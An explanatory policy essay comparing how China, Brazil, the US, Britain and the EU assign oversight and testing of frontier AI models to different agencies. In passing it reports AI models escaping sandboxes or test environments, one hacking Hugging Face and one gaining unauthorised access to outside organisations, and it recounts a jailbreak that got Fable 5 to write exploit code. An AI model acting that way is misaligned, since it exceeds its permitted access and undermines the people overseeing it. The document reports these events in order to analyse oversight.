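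The legal basis is Article 17 of the Interim Measures, which requires a security assessment and a filing from anyone who provides a generative AI service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers any general chatbot open to the public. The Measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

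If the company offers its own model, it then goes through the full filing, which starts at the local cyberspace office and ends with CAC in Beijing. If its app calls a model that another company has already filed, it only has to register with the local office.

Most of the work is in the security assessment, which companies base on the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025. The standard is formally only recommended, but its drafters wrote it to support filing and registration, so a company that ignores it takes a risk. CNCERT, Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and a police research institute were among the many organisations that helped write it.

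The company first samples each source of training data, before and after collecting from it, and rejects the source if more than 5 per cent of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy". It then builds a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, which it updates every week, and three banks of test questions, which it updates every month. The main bank has at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out bad answers. The second has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. The third has at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, so a model cannot pass by refusing to discuss anything sensitive.

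| Check | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the main question bank, judged by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers to the main question bank, judged by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
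| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The company runs these tests itself or pays an outside evaluator. It sends the results to the provincial office with its other documents and lets officials try the service. Specialised CAC teams have also audited models, and Singer and Sheehan report that the audits focused on whether the models answered politically sensitive questions appropriately.

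The rules on recommendation algorithms give officials 30 working days to process a complete filing, but the Interim Measures set no deadline for reviewing a model, and a filing commonly takes several months. Baidu showed its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August, when the first group of companies were approved.

A successful applicant has to display the model's name and filing number in its product. The standard also requires it to keep monitoring the service and repeat its own assessment after an important update. The standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies are competing so fiercely and updating models so often.

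CAC cleared 64 services in 2023, 238 in 2024 and 446 in 2025, for a total of 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 the total had risen by almost 500 to 1,245, with another 955 applications registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Officials are either working much faster than in 2023 or looking less closely at each service, and the published lists do not show which.

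### What the tests leave out

The main objection to CAC is that this procedure hardly measures how dangerous a model is. The question bank covers 31 types of risk. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", which include inciting people to overthrow the system and harming the national image, but also promoting terrorism or violence. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as infringing copyright, and seven are violations of individual rights such as privacy. The last two are inaccuracy and unhelpfulness in sensitive uses like medicine. The tests are therefore not purely political, and many other countries share several of these concerns. But none of the 31 covers a model's ability to break into computers, help someone make a biological weapon or escape its operator's control. The standard also requires companies to check their models for hidden backdoors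 and watch for attacks on them, but these measures protect the model from outsiders and don't test what it could do to others.

The method is as much of a problem as the list. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass. That tolerance is sensible for political content because, as Singer and Sheehan point out, a chatbot's slip about Taiwan or Tiananmen reaches one user, while a post on social media can reach millions. But one complete answer that helps with a pathogen might be enough to cause harm. People who test for dangerous abilities try to get the most out of a model, using tools and repeated attempts and sometimes removing its safeguards, because a determined attacker would do the same. Counting the share of acceptable answers to prepared questions cannot replace this kind of testing.

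Companies must file because their service could influence the public, so a company that uses a powerful model only to write its own code or speed up its own research does not have to file. Yet a model could get out of control inside the company that built it. The requirement also covers only services offered in China, but several leading Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download and run abroad.

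Critics would say that this is bound to happen when a government puts a regulator created for something else in charge of safety. The agency's original purpose crowds out the new one, because its staff know the old work and their superiors judge them on it. Asia Society notes that CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. Officials under him probably have more to fear from a chatbot that insults the leadership than from an unmeasured biological risk.

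There is some direct evidence for this. TC260, the standards committee that works under CAC's guidance, published its first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, which raised the possibility that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The national standard drafted by the same committee came out seven months later and included no tests for any of these behaviours. Part of the reason may be that the standard was developed from a technical document from February 2024, before the framework existed.

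### Does the Governance Framework answer the objection?

Version 2.0 of the framework, from September 2025, is the best evidence CAC's defenders have that the agency, which sponsored it, is interested in more than censorship. It covers the misuse of AI in cyber attacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it introduces a system for grading risks by severity. China Daily reported that it lists loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons as a risk, because developers train models on broad datasets that may include the basics of such weapons. It goes further than its predecessor on loss of control of AI, describing a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in a model's intelligence, after which the model acquires resources and seeks power. It also adds preventing loss of control to its governing principles, and an appendix states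 that humans must keep ultimate control.

The framework is guidance, however, and doesn't require any company to run tests. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* interprets it as a way for CAC to keep its influence through TC260 while holding back from new binding rules. Any obligations would come through technical standards, which companies would have to meet to file. Sheehan says the framework now serves as the roadmap for batches of these standards.

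By December 2026 that had not happened for dangerous abilities. The nearest thing to a binding rule is a set of guidelines on AI agents that CAC issued jointly with other agencies in May. They require developers to improve at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and name "operational loss of control" as a risk. As described in AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), these are duties to manage agents rather than a test to pass before release. Chinese standards allow developers to commission an outside safety assessment but do not require one. According to Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing and one of the best-known Chinese scholars of AI regulation, China does not require regular red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. She says it relies mainly on researchers' ethics and on their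 telling the government in time (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*).

Work on new standards has focused on other matters. The six priorities that TC260 set for 2026, listed by the newsletter AI Safety in China, include the safety of agents, AI companions, guardrails and personal data protection, but not biological misuse. In July the government published a draft standard that would sort AI applications into five risk levels. China Briefing describes it as reaching well beyond conventional cybersecurity, but it does not cover model testing.

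The best sign of change comes from the State Council, which sits above CAC. On 29 June, in a meeting chaired by Premier Li Qiang, it called for better systems of AI testing and certification and for a tiered approach. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) concludes that Beijing is preparing to make model releases depend on tests. In July the NDRC, the planning agency, said it would speed up work on an AI law. In September TC260 replaced version 2.0 of the framework with version 3.0, which is also guidance. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) adds an appendix on managing the risks of agents and warns that models are beginning to improve themselves in ways that could outrun human control.

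In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a sandbox, a sealed testing environment, during a test at Britain's AI Security Institute. CAC's public notices list the names and filing numbers of services but no results of this kind, so outsiders can't tell whether Chinese officials had already seen the behaviour.

These facts fit the crowding-out argument fairly well. CAC drafted rules within five months when chatbots threatened its control of information, but more than two years after first describing loss of control, it has not required anyone to test for it. Another explanation fits almost as well. After ChatGPT, China's leaders thought their companies were behind, so they told regulators to go easier on them, and the NDRC gained influence over AI policy. A different agency would have received the same instructions. No other Chinese ministry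 has required such tests either, and neither has the United States, where no internet regulator is involved. The content mandate has clearly shaped which tests exist, but whether it has prevented others is less clear.

CAC's defenders can still argue that the remaining step is small. Every public chatbot in China must go through a filing system, and officials could add tests for cyber and biological abilities to the standard behind it. Congress would have to pass a law for the United States to reach the same point. But the tests would be of a new kind, and CAC and its technical bodies may not have the people to design them. The government would also have to change the filing rule so that a model's abilities decide whether its developer must file, even if the public never uses the model.

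### Brazil's two candidates

In Brazil, by contrast, two agencies could each claim to be the natural regulator of online services. Anatel, the telecoms regulator, dates from 1997, has offices across the country and can order internet providers to block a site. The data protection authority, the ANPD, began work only in late 2020 with a small staff, but Brazil's data law applies to anyone who handles personal data, including companies that train AI.

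Anatel made its bid in 2023, when Congress was debating a bill on online platforms and had dropped the idea of a new supervisory body. Anatel's president, Carlos Baigorri, argued that the agency already had the structure for the job, much the same argument made for CAC. The bill stalled. The ANPD strengthened its own claim by using its existing powers. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data, and lifted the order at the end of August after the company agreed to inform users and make it easier for them to object.

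Politicians have since favoured the ANPD. In December 2024 the Senate passed an AI bill that would make the ANPD the coordinator of a national system in which Anatel and other regulators keep responsibility for their own sectors. In September 2025 President Lula signed a law to protect children online, chose the ANPD to enforce it and upgraded the authority to a full regulatory agency. Anatel received the narrower task of passing blocking orders to internet providers.

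Brazil passed over the agency with more staff and offices, which suggests that these resources matter less than the argument for the internet regulator assumes. Legislators seem to have given more weight to the ANPD's concern with people's rights. That choice could also crowd out other AI risks, since an authority built to protect personal data may treat AI mainly as a privacy problem. The children's law, which took effect in March 2026, gave the ANPD a firm mandate over online services. Its claim to AI was weaker because the Chamber of Deputies had ended 2025 without voting on the Senate's bill, so the ANPD entered 2026 with only its data protection powers to use against an AI developer.

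## The case for a technology or industry ministry

The Chinese and Brazilian regulators base their claims on powers over online services. The argument for a technology or industry ministry, which usually has fewer such powers, is that it knows the industry. Its officials already deal with the engineers who build frontier models and the committees that write technical standards, and companies tend to trust them more than they trust censors or police. The United States, Britain and the European Union have each put their main testing or oversight unit in a body of this kind.

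### What such a host offers

The first advantage is experience with measurement. There is still no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is, and developing one is more like writing engineering standards than enforcing laws. NIST, the US standards institute, has more than 120 years of practice at this. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the industry has no common scale for how serious a jailbreak is, so developers don't know which to fix first and governments don't know when to step in. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. Standards institutes have long brought competing companies together to do this kind of work.

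The same knowledge can also serve several policies. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, nearly two fifths of the recommendations in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan involve the Commerce Department. The department needs people who understand AI models so that it can write standards, find security flaws and decide which technology to keep from rivals. The Federation admits that federal hiring and pay rules make such people hard to recruit, so it wants the department to sponsor a separate research centre.

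Companies also cooperate more readily with a tester that cannot punish them. NIST reported in May 2026 that developers frequently gave its testing centre models with reduced or removed safeguards. This requires a lot of trust, since a leak of such a model would be dangerous and a bad result would be embarrassing. A regulator with the power to fine could demand the same access, but it would probably get it later, after legal negotiations.

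Finally, a civilian body can work in the open. When Britain's institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024, it shared the results with its American counterpart under an agreement between them, as MeriTalk reported. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark made with CAISSI to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Outside experts can criticise a published benchmark like this one, but not the NSA's classified benchmark for cyber ability.

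### Three Chinese ministries

China first gave the lead on AI to its Ministry of Science and Technology, which coordinated work on the government's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. According to Singer and Sheehan, the ministry set up advisory committees and directed money to research and applications, while CAC had only a marginal role. Regulation was light because the leadership thought China still had to catch up.

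The science ministry began to lose that lead around 2020. By then recommendation algorithms were choosing news and videos for hundreds of millions of people, and the leadership worried about what they saw. CAC wrote the new rules, and the science ministry became clearly secondary. In March 2023, a government reorganisation moved the science ministry's work on high-tech industrial policy to MIIT.

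The NDRC later rose for the opposite reason. Leaders were worried about a weak economy and about falling behind after ChatGPT. The NDRC was the second of seven bodies to sign the 2023 rules on generative AI, after CAC. Singer and Sheehan explain that signing order partly reflects influence in the Chinese system and affects budgets and careers. The NDRC also became more prominent through its reviews of how new regulations would affect the economy and business confidence. Such a review could soften a safety rule that costs companies too much, but it cannot show whether a model is dangerous.

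MIIT is the closest of the three to the companies. Its research academy, CAICT, runs safety evaluations of models and hosts the secretariat of an industry alliance that organised voluntary safety commitments. Sixteen companies had announced these commitments by early 2025, and Singer and Sheehan find them very similar to those that companies from around the world made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. MIIT also set up its own AI standards committee at the end of 2024, alongside TC260, the committee that CAC guides.

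If CAICT found that a public chatbot was dangerous, however, MIIT could not cancel the filing that allows the chatbot to operate, because CAC controls filings. MIIT could threaten the company's telecoms licence, but that licence covers a whole website or app, so it is a clumsy way to demand a change to one model.

China's experience suggests that a ministry can lose its role as lead regulator even if it knows the industry well. The country's leaders gave more power to the science ministry when they wanted research, to CAC when they feared losing control of information, and to the NDRC when they wanted growth. A safety overseer in any of these agencies would face the same risk, since the leaders' priorities could change before its tests were ready.

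### A testing centre inside Commerce

The US centre has kept the same host, but its purpose has changed. On 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI, Commerce announced that it would create the AI Safety Institute within NIST. The institute received no power over companies. *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) lists its tasks as helping to develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and giving researchers places to test new risks.

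The institute instead gained access through memoranda that Anthropic and OpenAI each signed in August 2024, which covered major new models before and after release. In return, the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that neither memorandum was legally binding. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told FedScoop that the company was drawing on the institute's wide expertise to test its models rigorously.

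Trump's Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre would be the industry's "primary point of contact" in government and would concentrate on "demonstrable risks". The statement gave cyber attacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, but not loss of control. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Lutnick had promised a week earlier that the centre would check whether models were safe, but added that "we're not going to regulate it".

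Observers disagreed about how much this changed. Carvao (2025) thought the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation, and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the same core mission under a new name, with bipartisan and industry support. The centre's continued testing supports MacKenzie's view. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models.

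On 5 May 2026 the centre announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which cover tests before and after release and allow work in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies can take part and give regular feedback through a task force the centre convenes. Commerce had also renegotiated the older agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* noted that the announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering clearance of new models before release. The companies may have preferred a voluntary arrangement to such clearance. Later that month, Commerce removed the details of the three agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

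When the centre finds a danger, it can tell the developer and other agencies, but Transformer notes that nobody in the federal government or the companies is legally required to listen.

### The Fable 5 order

The government's response to Fable 5 in June 2026 tested this arrangement. Anthropic released the model on 9 June with strong safeguards. It gave a small group of cyber defence partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Officials then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw.

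Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick's 12 June letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

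The Commerce Department contains both the centre that knew the model and the office that controls exports, the combination that supporters of an industry host want. Yet the centre's expertise seems to have mattered little. Transformer reports that the centre appears to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and that its director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities. In Transformer's account, the outcome depended on a struggle among people close to the president, including the Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff, who pressed Commerce to help reopen access. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

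A good tester might have changed the decision. Anthropic says much weaker models found the same flaws in its tests, and even its small Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit. If so, the jailbreak exposed no special danger, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. It also says the centre's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed both were extremely strong, but the centre has not published its own account.

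The order also had a weak legal basis. Commerce relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies and on a rule against helping foreign military intelligence, and Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to use these to control every foreigner's access to a model. The department had advised in three opinions that remote use of software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. Even if the courts accepted the order, it would not have stopped an American from misusing Fable 5, because export law deals with foreigners. The shutdown reached everyone only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign.

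### Britain's institute in the technology department

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government created it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, without an act of Parliament. It has no legal existence apart from the department and cannot require companies to hand over models, so it needs their consent for access before release. Ministers can also change its remit by announcement. In February 2025 the technology secretary renamed it and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

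The British institute has no more legal authority than the American centre but seems to have more influence. Transformer points out that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none that the American centre found. This evidence is imperfect, since companies choose what to list and some American results may be secret. The institute also has far more money and staff, and its people are better connected. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser, and in September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, as interim director.

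When the institute finds a flaw, it tells the developer, which usually has good reason to fix it before criminals find it. The institute can also pass what it learns to the National Cyber Security Centre and to existing regulators. If a company refused to make a change, the institute could warn ministers, but ministers have no general law they could use to stop the release. A regulator such as the data protection authority could act only if the model broke the law that regulator enforces. The system relies on persuasion, which is easier while the prime minister's adviser helps to run the institute.

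### The EU AI Office

The EU has combined a technology department with enforcement powers. Its AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and answers to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, though WSGR Data Advisor (2026) explains that the powers formally belong to the Commission, which acts through the office.

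Developers must notify the European Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, and must assess and reduce its risks. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical talks with companies the "first tool of choice" for enforcing these duties, and presents the new powers as for use when talks are not enough.

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out how the office can then increase the pressure:

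1. It can require documents, such as safety reports and summaries of training data.
2. If these are insufficient, or if the Act's panel of scientific experts raises an alert about a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access to the model, including source code.
3. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk. In extreme cases it can require the company to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

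Before the last two steps, the office may hold a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers at the third step to deal with the risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum for Google's parent company at more than €9 billion.

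The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Virkkunen told Euractiv that they covered security, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). That summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office wrote to both companies after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

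The office could therefore demand more when the companies' own disclosures fell short, whereas the American centre and the British institute could only have asked again. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could even recall models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents.

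But the powers are untested, and legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. They probably disagree partly because the Act mainly regulates models that a company puts on the EU market, and the OpenAI agent got loose during a test. The office's unit for the riskiest models is also small for its task. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning the two companies and civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement.

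### Where consent runs out

Voluntary access has worked because both sides gain from it. The company learns of flaws before its customers do and can tell the public that a government has tested its model, while the government sees models it could not build. The arrangement is most fragile when a test matters most, because a serious finding may stop a release or embarrass a minister who has promised growth. Under the memoranda, a company that expects a bad result can legally hand over the model late, offer only the version with safeguards, or end the agreement.

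A minister can do just as much damage. Lutnick's Commerce Department rewrote the terms of the American agreements when its policy changed. The White House removed the centre's director in April 2026, and officials stopped its public reports in June. Reuters relayed a report that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre that spring. According to the same report, the White House later blamed poor coordination with Commerce for its plan to move three of the centre's officials. None of this needed a vote in Congress, because no law sets out the centre's job. In June the House science committee advanced a bill to change that, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

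Critics also worry that the testers are too close to the companies. Commerce exists to promote American business, and the centre's duties include defending American companies against foreign regulation. Scale, a partner in DualChem, is helping to create the government's tests, and Meta, which builds frontier models, bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025. In its June announcement, Anthropic promised to place technical staff alongside government evaluators and to give the government computing power for testing. This help improves the tests but also makes the testers depend on the company they are testing. Some members of the House science committee have considered moving the centre to the Energy, War or State Department because they see a conflict with Commerce's mission.

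Supporters reply that a testing body does not need to be a regulator. In their view, companies are open with the centre because it cannot punish them, and giving it a veto would make them guarded. Other agencies can write and enforce rules using its results. Lutnick's promise not to regulate was a political version of this argument. The best evidence for it is the British institute, which, despite its lack of powers, has found flaws that companies then acknowledged.

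Separating testing from enforcement is reasonable, but it works only if someone with power has to respond to the findings. In June the United States had a tester and an enforcer in the same department, and the enforcer could ignore the tester. The American road safety agency avoids this problem by doing both jobs. According to ABC News, it crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national safety standards. Carmakers must meet those standards whether or not they trust the agency. A testing body without powers would need something closer to the EU's method, in which an alert from the scientific panel gives the AI Office grounds to evaluate a model, though the office still decides whether to act.

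American proposals so far would only partly close the gap. The House bill would make the centre permanent and order a study of whether it needs more authority and whether it should leave NIST. A broader draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would move it out of NIST but keep it in Commerce, where it would license independent auditors of frontier models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

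## The case for the security services

A tester in the Commerce Department can show that a model writes working attack code, but only someone with a security clearance can say whether that code would get into a defended military network, or whether a model's answer about a warhead is correct. Intelligence agencies, police ministries and the bodies that look after nuclear weapons employ such people and have money and powers that a standards institute lacks. In Washington, these agencies won a large part of the frontier AI mandate in 2026, though by autumn the White House was taking over much of the work.

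### What the secrets are good for

To judge whether a model makes hackers more dangerous, an evaluator has to know what the best hackers can do without it. The NSA knows this from watching foreign attackers and breaking into foreign networks itself. A published test also becomes less useful over time, because developers may train their next models on it and attackers can learn from it what the defenders are worried about. *‘It feels like early COVID’*, a CNN report by Hadas Gold from late August, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, on the problem of whether a model knows classified information and might leak it, which only a government can properly check. Adler wanted Commerce's testing centre to do this work, but its testers would still need the security agencies to tell them which answers are secret.

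The NSA has far more resources than the Commerce centre. Its budget is classified, but it was $10.8 billion a year according to documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. The Commerce centre has less than $15 million and about 30 staff. Most of the NSA's money pays for things unrelated to AI, but it could fund a testing team the size of Britain's institute with a tiny share of its budget. Its staff already hold security clearances, which new recruits may wait months to get, and it has secure buildings where it could keep a model that has no safeguards.

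Intelligence agencies have also grown more confident about testing. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former federal official recalls that the agencies used to need a lot of "hand holding" from the companies, which explained what they expected each model to do. The official thought the agencies were now ready to examine models on their own.

Finally, security services can act on what they find. Police can open an investigation, and in some countries they can order a company to hand over its systems. The NSA cannot order an American developer to do anything, so this argument is stronger in Vietnam or China than in the United States.

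### Nuclear tests in the Energy Department

The National Nuclear Security Administration's work with Anthropic, which began in April 2024, is the best working example of a security agency testing models. American law treats much information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. Anthropic's staff therefore cannot have the information they would need to tell whether a model's detailed answer would help someone build a bomb. The agency's specialists do have it, so they questioned the models in a Top Secret setting, starting with Claude 3 Sonnet.

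From this work, the agency also drew up a list of warning signs that it could share with people who had no clearance. Anthropic used the list to write hundreds of artificial conversations and build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. In August 2025 the company announced that the classifier had been 96 per cent accurate in early tests and was running on real traffic. A list of warning signs reveals far less than the physics behind it, and this is probably the best answer to the complaint that secret testing helps nobody outside.

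Los Alamos, a Department of Energy laboratory, agreed in 2024 to study with OpenAI how models might help people with laboratory biology. The department's laboratories also own some of the world's fastest supercomputers, so they could test a model without running it on the developer's machines. The department already belongs to a taskforce that Commerce's centre set up in 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists Defense, Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health among the other members, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

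In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that the Energy Department evaluate all frontier models. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to join the department's testing programme and hand over information such as code and training data on request. A developer that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The tests would cover loss of control as well as weapons.

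The proposal would immediately bring expertise and authority on nuclear risks together in one department. On loss of control, the department has no obvious head start over Commerce's centre and would have to hire from the same small pool of experts. Congress has not passed the bill, and the three frontier AI bills that Hashim and colleagues compared in 2026 would all give the role to Commerce.

### The contest of 2026

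By May 2026 three groups in the Trump administration were competing for control of frontier AI, a contest participants called a "knife fight", according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. Commerce wanted to keep testing voluntary and civilian. National security officials wanted intelligence agencies to examine models before release, and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president, proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees all American intelligence agencies. A third group, close to the industry, thought any regulation would slow American companies down. The outcome mattered more after April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it held back from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

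Commerce moved first, with its testing agreements of 5 May. Within days the White House told the centre to delete the announcement of the agreements because it conflicted with an order Trump planned to sign, according to Hadas Gold's sources. The White House also barred the centre's staff from meetings with other agencies.

Trump was due to sign that order on 21 May but called it off hours beforehand, saying he disliked parts of it and it might weaken the United States against China. The draft gave the government 90 days with a new model and had the NSA run classified evaluations. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI czar until March, helped persuade Trump to wait, and dropped his opposition when the 90 days became 30, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Some people in the industry had wanted 14. *Artificial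 Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, found one other notable change. The security agencies must now also consult the Commerce secretary, whose department had started the government's testing of models.

Trump signed the revised order on 2 June. The White House text gives each of three agencies its own job:

- The NSA leads on judging models. Its director decides which ones count as covered frontier models, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
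- The Treasury runs the clearinghouse for software flaws.
- CISA strengthens the defences of civilian agencies and helps rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

A participating developer first asks the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If the classified benchmark shows that it does, the developer can grant the 30-day window, and the developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who get the model next. After that, the developer may release the model when it likes. The Brennan Center points out that it is unclear what happens if the testers have not finished after 30 days or still disagree with the developer about a flaw.

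The order also came with no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically asked for 2027 funds for the clearinghouse. The Brennan Center says that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under Trump, and that the Treasury knows how to protect banks but lacks the expertise to lead on AI. Of the three agencies, only the NSA had resources close to those that make security services attractive as overseers, and it too had lost its leaders in a political purge the year before.

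In a separate memorandum signed on 5 June, Trump told national security agencies to give their own staff the most advanced models. Axios' *AI+ Government* lists an October deadline for a partnership in which these agencies and the companies would share intelligence on threats and attack models together to find the models' weaknesses. Within four days, Trump had made the security agencies both examiners and customers of the same developers.

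### Eighteen days in June

The government used none of this machinery when it forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline on 12 June. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent what his researchers had found. After about 24 hours of scrambling, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which in export law tells a single company that it needs a licence. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger. Hadas Gold reports that at about that time officials also wanted OpenAI to limit its strongest model to government-approved partners.

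The models were offline for 18 days. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that when Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, he cited an evaluation by Commerce's export bureau of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands. He did not mention the NSA's judgement, and the classified benchmark was not due until August.

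Rasser complains that one company's unverified claim about another company's product decided what the whole world could use. This complaint fits the case for the security services. If the benchmark had been running, the NSA could have compared the Amazon researchers' jailbreak with what other models and ordinary hacking tools could already do, and told the president whether the jailbreak mattered. But Lutnick had no duty to consult the NSA, so even a better tester might have gone unused, as Commerce's own centre apparently did.

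### From the August framework to the Super Intelligence Force

CBS News found that the August testing framework was still unpublished on 10 September, but officials have told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This is a large gap because developers cannot recall these models after release. The exemption covers American companies as well as Chinese laboratories, which Washington could hardly have made hand over models early. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that month, "We want access to all the models." He did not say which companies had agreed, and Defense One could not confirm that the programme was fully running.

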